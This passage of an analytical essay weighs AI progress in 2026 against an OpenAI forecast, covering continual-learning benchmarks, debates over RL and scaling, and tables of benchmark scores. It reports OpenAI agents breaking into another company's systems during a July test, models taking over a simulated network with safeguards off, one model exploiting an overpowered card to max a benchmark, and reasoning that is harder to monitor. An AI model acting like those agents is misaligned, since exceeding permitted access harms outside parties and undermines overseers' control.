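The models made basic mistakes. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and so gets about 15 rounds a day. A random player loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, and practice didn't help. They also experimented very little. Epoch counts 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the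 weakest, but models used a single type for at least half of their practice games.

Epoch also gave the models advice from an experienced player. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble applying lessons as well as finding them. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

The scores changed greatly within three months. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, which lists the work of one of the benchmark's creators. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential, but the best human player in Epoch's trial had found the same trick. Epoch then banned the card so that the benchmark would measure broader skill. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that frontier models score above the median person on average and occasionally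 match the best. The comparison group was only 13 people, recruited through the creators' networks.

A high score doesn't prove that a model has learned anything from practice, because it may simply have started out strong. Epoch therefore also calculates a learning score:

learning score = best of two games after eight practice games − best of two games with no practice

A model that completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 3. In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a score of 5 in one setting, and other frontier models had scores of 2 to 3. If fixed weights made learning from experience impossible, these scores would have stayed near zero.

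However, Epoch found that extending a run from 10 playthroughs to 18 made little difference. A system that learned as Sutton wants should have continued to improve. Later models may do better, but Epoch dropped the longer runs in September to save money.

In an outside audit, Generality Labs praised the game but argued that Epoch's memory set-up held the models back. Epoch accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most the models can learn. Changing only when compaction begins can move some models' scores by one to three objectives.

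*EdgeBench*, from the Seed research group at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports more optimistic results. The researchers had agents work on tasks for long periods and found that average performance followed an S-shaped curve. Across generations of models, the speed of learning doubled roughly every three months. But an agent can raise its score during a long run by doing more work, without learning anything useful for another task.

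Frequent releases also make up for some of what a single model can't learn. On another of Epoch's benchmarks, based on the card game Slay the Spire, frontier models went within months from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A new release can have skills the previous one lacked, but it doesn't help a company that wants its own copy to remember a recent mistake.

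### Tasks that are hard to grade

In November 2025, Sutskever explained the limits of RL to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*. In the simplest form of RL, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution. The training procedure then grades the solution and applies that one grade to every step, so the model learns nothing until the end. If the rounds run one after another, a 30-day training run has time for 4,320 rounds of a ten-minute task but only 15 of a two-day task. In law or medicine, even the final grade may be unreliable.

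Sutskever also thought companies unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble benchmarks. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student who also does very well, but practises for only 100 hours, will probably have the better career because her ability is more general. He thought this might explain why a model could do well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

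The strongest version of this argument is that RL works *only* where a program can check the answer. This implies that models would have improved at mathematics and programming in 2026 but not elsewhere. Pachocki disagreed in April, when he spoke of encouraging signs on hard-to-grade tasks and of models learning to judge partial progress. He added that pretraining alone gives them some idea of what good unfinished work looks like.

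Sutskever doesn't hold that strongest version. He expects RL to use a "value function", an estimate partway through a task of how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Pachocki's remedy is much the same, so the two disagree less about the direction of research than about how far current models are from generalizing as people do.

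There is little public evidence about hard-to-grade work. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it quoted Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, as saying the model was markedly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at complex legal tasks. OpenAI selected that quotation, so it is weak evidence. Anthropic's test of research judgement is stronger evidence. Newer models did better on it than older ones, but still usually lost to a researcher's good choices.

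So RL seems to work on more than checkable answers, but it probably works best on them, as Pachocki conceded in his September essay. This matters for his forecast because AI research includes deciding which experiment to run, which is hard to grade and which people still mostly do themselves.

### Running out of data and scale

Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling", when companies could reliably improve a model by adding data and computing power. He argued that this period was ending because the supply of pretraining data is finite. He said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. The usual scaling relation, in which huge increases in computing power bring modest reductions in error, partly supports this view.

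François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, made a similar case in 2025. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5 was far larger than its predecessors but scored only about 10% on his benchmark, while people scored above 95%.

Developers can generate more training data with AI, but Sutton calls this "a big mistake". A program that generates data can describe only a small, simplified world, and he thinks the resulting errors will matter. Javed adds that people still have to decide what data is worth generating, and asks who would do it if the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic all went on vacation. By 2026 the companies' agents were doing some of this work, as when GPT-5.4 wrote training data for GPT-5.5, though OpenAI's staff still decided what to work on.

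Sutskever and Chollet were largely right that larger pretraining runs would not be enough, but progress sped up because developers added RL and let models reason for longer. Chollet identified 2024 as the year research turned towards methods that let a model adapt while it works on a problem. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result came on the third version of Chollet's test. Scale still matters too, and Pachocki said in April that many improvements in continual learning would "simply come from scale".

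### Eventual limits

Predictions that language models would stall by 2026 were wrong, given the benchmark trends to April and the mathematics results that followed. Most of the sceptics' forecasts were more careful. Two days after The Decoder's article on his interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements and would not stall, although "something important" would still be missing. Continued progress in 2026 is consistent with this view.

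LeCun's forecast is easier to test. He said at Brown that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. That forecast runs until April 2031. If OpenAI builds a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, as it plans, the forecast will be hard to defend. Sutton expects language models to have "a good run" before systems that learn from experience threaten them, but doesn't say when.

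Whether the sceptics are right also depends on how much a system can change and still count as a language model. Reasoning training was a new idea when o1 came out, and developers built it on top of the old method. Continual learning might be added the same way. Pachocki expects "more ideas and steps" beyond scaling, so his view doesn't require today's methods to work forever, only that OpenAI find the next idea before the gains from them shrink too far. If that takes several years, progress could level off for a while even if language models aren't a dead end.

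## What happened in the months after the forecast

Pachocki expected "pretty significant" improvements in the short term, "extremely significant" ones in the medium term, and a pace that kept increasing. By early December 2026 the first two predictions looked right. OpenAI's models were clearly better by July, and from May onwards AI produced results in mathematics and computer security well beyond anything public in April. It is less clear that the pace increased. Broad measures of capability rose about as fast as before, but solutions to famous mathematical problems arrived many times faster than ever before.

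### Making the forecast testable

Pachocki gave no dates, so checking the forecast means choosing some. Three months seems a fair length for the short term and up to a year for the medium term, though these are the author's choices. On that basis, the short term ended on 23 July 2026 and the medium term runs until 23 April 2027, so a verdict on the medium term in December can only be provisional.

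Models had been improving for years, so confirming that the pace had increased would require larger gains after April than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. On the ECI, Epoch's general score, the trend for reasoning models was about 14 points a year, so a rise of 3.5 points in three months would only match it.

Whether the forecast was right also depends on whose models it covered. Pachocki spoke about what OpenAI saw coming, but also about "AI capabilities improvement", which could include every company. If OpenAI sped up only enough to catch its rivals, the forecast would be right about OpenAI but wrong about the industry as a whole.

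### The baseline in April

When GPT-5.5 launched, OpenAI reported that it scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests long command-line tasks, compared with 75.1% for GPT-5.4. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 27.1%.

An internal version of GPT-5.5 had also helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some kind of order is bound to appear in it. A later mathematical proof would therefore count as a new ability only if it were more important or came with many more such proofs.

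The benchmarks changed after April, so comparing scores directly is misleading. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of its next models, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% on a second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, about twice its April score of 35.4%. The new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83%, a gain of about ten points on the same version. Comparing Sol's score with the April figure would make the gain look like almost 48 points. Terminal-Bench also changed, first to version 2.1 and later to a much harder version 4.0.

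### Three new models

OpenAI released three new top models between the press call and early December. The benchmark scores below come from its own announcements, except the last, which is calculated from the 5.2-point gain over GPT-6 Astra reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Agents' Last Exam tests long professional tasks in 55 fields. A dash means there is no score to compare.

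| Model | Released in 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agents' Last Exam | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 72.5% | 85.6% | – | 46.9% | 159 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 83.0% | 88.8% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 97.6% | – | 57.9% | 59.3% | 166 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | – | – | – | 64.5% | – |

The two newer ECI scores come from Lee's analysis for Epoch, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The GPT-5.5 score comes from Epoch's 1 September data, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161, so the two editions differ by about a point.

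Percentages are a poor guide to speed, because a model that already scores 90% can gain only ten more points. The odds of success, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate, don't have that ceiling. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, a steady rise in capability multiplies a model's odds on a given test by the same factor every month. That factor is:

monthly factor = (later odds / earlier odds)^(30 / days between releases)

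GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% on FrontierMath, which is odds of 2.6 (72.5 to 27.5), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%, which is odds of 4.9 (83 to 17). The releases were 77 days apart, so the odds grew by a factor of 1.27 per month. If progress were speeding up, this monthly factor would rise from left to right in the table.

| Test | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra |
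|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 1.27 (v1) | 1.27 (v2) | 3.1 (v2) | – |
| Terminal-Bench | 1.33 (2.0) | 1.12 (2.1) | 1.57 (4.0) | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | – | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.09 |

Factors from different versions of a test are only roughly comparable, because one version may separate good models from mediocre ones more sharply than another. This affects the whole Terminal-Bench row and the first step on FrontierMath.

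### The first three months

Progress on these tests had not accelerated by July. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 in mathematics at the same monthly rate as GPT-5.5 had improved on GPT-5.4, and at a slower rate on command-line tasks.

The ECI shows a similar pattern. The top score on 23 April was GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, a score of 162.5, and no model had beaten that by 23 July. The top score had risen by less than a point in three months, when the trend would have added about 3.5. That comparison makes progress look slower than it was, because GPT-5.5 Pro had come out about a point and a half above the trend line. By 23 July the line had reached 163.7, so Fable 5 was only slightly below it and well inside Epoch's 90% range for the next leading model, which began at 160.5.

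The improvements were still useful. GDPval-AA compares models' work on tasks from many occupations and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points higher than GPT-5.5, which under the usual Elo formula means that a judge would prefer its work about 81% of the time. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5%, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.5.

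OpenAI also reported a gain on tasks taken from AI research, such as finding faults in a research system or improving another model. The combined score rose from 41.7% to 57.9%. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 56.3% and beat Sol on two of the four tests. OpenAI wrote the tests, so outsiders can't check how well they represent its research, but Pachocki's argument about AI speeding up research depends on gains of this kind.

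"Pretty significant" seems a fair description of all this, so the short-term half of the forecast came true. But it was an easy forecast to make, because OpenAI had been releasing better models every few weeks, and the improvement by July was no faster than expected from that trend.

### The jump to GPT-6 Astra

The strongest evidence of acceleration on OpenAI's benchmarks comes from the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The monthly factor on FrontierMath rose from 1.27 to 3.1. OpenAI reported that the score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, rose from 22.4% to 64.6%.

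The FrontierMath figure could change a lot with just a few problems because the test is small. Most of the published scores are consistent with a set of 41 problems, in which case 97.6% would mean that Astra failed one. If it had failed three, the factor would have been about 1.7, which is still an acceleration but a much smaller one.

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra using its own settings, but EconoTimes (2026) reports 62.7% for the standard set-up. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is probably the fairer comparison, and it is still a very large gain for eight weeks.

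On Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, the monthly factor stayed close to 1.1 through all three releases, so OpenAI's progress on long professional tasks was steady but did not speed up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, combines many tests in its Intelligence Index, on which Astra scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But on projects lasting several weeks, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 90 Elo points higher, enough for a judge to prefer its work about 63% of the time.

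OpenAI may have put more effort into some abilities than others. Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The same model could look like a leap or an ordinary upgrade, depending on whether someone considers only the mathematics or only the professional tasks.

### The general trend

On the ECI, which averages over these differences, Astra scored 166, very close to the 165.3 that Epoch's trend line predicted for its release date. The line includes one model released after the press call, Claude Fable 5, but without it the prediction would still be 165.1.

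This doesn't rule out a faster pace, because even a doubling could have gone unnoticed on this index after four months. If the pace had doubled to about 28 points a year on the day Pachocki spoke, the expected score on 3 September would have been about 170.5, still within Epoch's 90% range for a model on the old trend, which ran up to 170.8.

OpenAI's pace may have picked up. Its standard models rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 158.7 with GPT-5.5, or about 12 points a year. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the gain was six or seven points in a little over four months, or between 17 and 20 points a year. The top score in the field rose more slowly over the same months because the leader in April was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored three points higher than the standard GPT-5.5. Each model's score has a margin of error of about three points, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI sped up.

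METR's time horizon showed changes of pace clearly in the past, but it is little help for these months. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have been about 64 hours by December, twice the length of METR's longest tasks.

Part of the autumn's progress was in price. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model in September. It also finds that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. That drop took eleven weeks. The ECI doesn't reflect it because it doesn't measure cost, but cheaper models matter a great deal to a laboratory that runs thousands of agents.

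For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its staff, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the ECI by then.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems have no answer key or top score, so they avoid the difficulty with saturated tests. In May 2026, within weeks of the press call, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane, and guessed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

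The result came so soon that Pachocki may already have seen this model, or an earlier version of it, when he spoke. If so, he was partly describing unannounced OpenAI work, which makes his forecast better informed but less impressive as a prediction.

OpenAI released two more results with GPT-6 Astra, both about the gaps between prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that number to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years.

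A count published on the forum LessWrong in early December is harder to dismiss than individual results, which could be lucky and which companies select for publicity. The user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year. The previous record for a single year was four.

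All of those six months came after Pachocki's forecast, and nobody could have predicted results like these from any trend before April. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI was not mainly resolving conjectures that a single counterexample could refute.

But a burst of solutions can occur even if models aren't improving any faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's mathematical ability rises by a steady ten points a year and that most famous open problems need an ability between 160 and 165. The model solves almost none of them while it climbs from 140 to 160, then solves most of them in the next six months. Something like this probably happened in 2026, together with the faster improvement in mathematics that Astra's scores suggest.

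The distinction hardly matters for the medium-term forecast. Pachocki promised "extremely significant" improvements, and a system that helps resolve a third of the most-discussed problems in a subject within half a year is extremely significant, however steadily it reached that point. The distinction matters more for his claim about the pace of progress, for which the count is good evidence in mathematics but weak evidence elsewhere.

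### A network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into

Computer security shows a similar change. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

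The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the models ran with their safeguards off, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. Still, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

The change from never finishing to always finishing overstates how much the underlying ability improved. An attack on a network requires many steps in sequence, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing, as Dubois said of agents' work in general. With only a handful of attempts, the first model could easily look incapable and the second almost certain to succeed.

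OpenAI's own tests suggest that the underlying gain was large anyway. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws that became known between June and August 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 39%. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

### What held OpenAI back

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after deciding that the model's hacking ability might reach "critical", the top level in its risk framework. Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organizations first and kept its most powerful security features for a small group of trusted testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses to write working attacks even for known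 flaws.

OpenAI also limited some of its training over the summer, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July. Pachocki mentioned this brief slowdown in his September essay and called for more slowdowns.

Neither delay can explain much of what the general index shows. At 14 points a year, the index rises about 1.2 points a month. If Astra had come out two months earlier with the same abilities, it would have been about three points above the trend, still within Epoch's 90% range.

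Delays make a model's release date a less reliable guide to what OpenAI could do at the time. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and released it the following March. He adds that whenever the company has a new model, "all we see is just flaws in the previous one". This may be part of why the public record looked slow to Pachocki. Someone who works with the next model every day tends to find the current one disappointing, even if it is much better than last year's.

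Brockman said OpenAI was also still short of chips, although Astra's training run was its first on more than 100,000 of them. OpenAI's own agents were using more of the supply, with the share of research computing that went to running coding models inside the company growing 100-fold in the six months to July. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, which was presumably tiny.

Safety concerns could slow releases more than they did in 2026. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but released the model anyway and called better monitoring a research priority. If OpenAI delays a later model until it can monitor that model properly, as Pachocki's essay suggests it might have to, public releases could slow while the technology is still advancing quickly.

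### The medium-term forecast so far

Pachocki's medium-term forecast has already come true in mathematics and computer security, with more than four months left. By December 2026, "pretty significant" would probably understate the changes since April. The case is much weaker in ordinary professional work, because scores on Agents' Last Exam have been steady and Epoch found that no model could yet replace its staff.

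OpenAI deserves much of the credit for the specific results. Its models disproved Erdős's conjecture, improved the bounds on prime gaps and took over the UK institute's network. Other companies were close behind and sometimes ahead. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and came out a month earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 still led GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in November. So the forecast was about as accurate for the field as for OpenAI alone.

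It is unclear whether the pace of progress "kept increasing". It increased in research mathematics and probably in security, but the broadest measures show no clear increase. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because that speed-up began in late 2025, before Pachocki spoke.

It should be clearer from the ECI by the end of the medium term whether progress has sped up. On the old trend, the top score on 23 April 2027 would be about 174. If the pace had doubled when Pachocki spoke, it would be about 188, a larger difference than the margins of error could explain.
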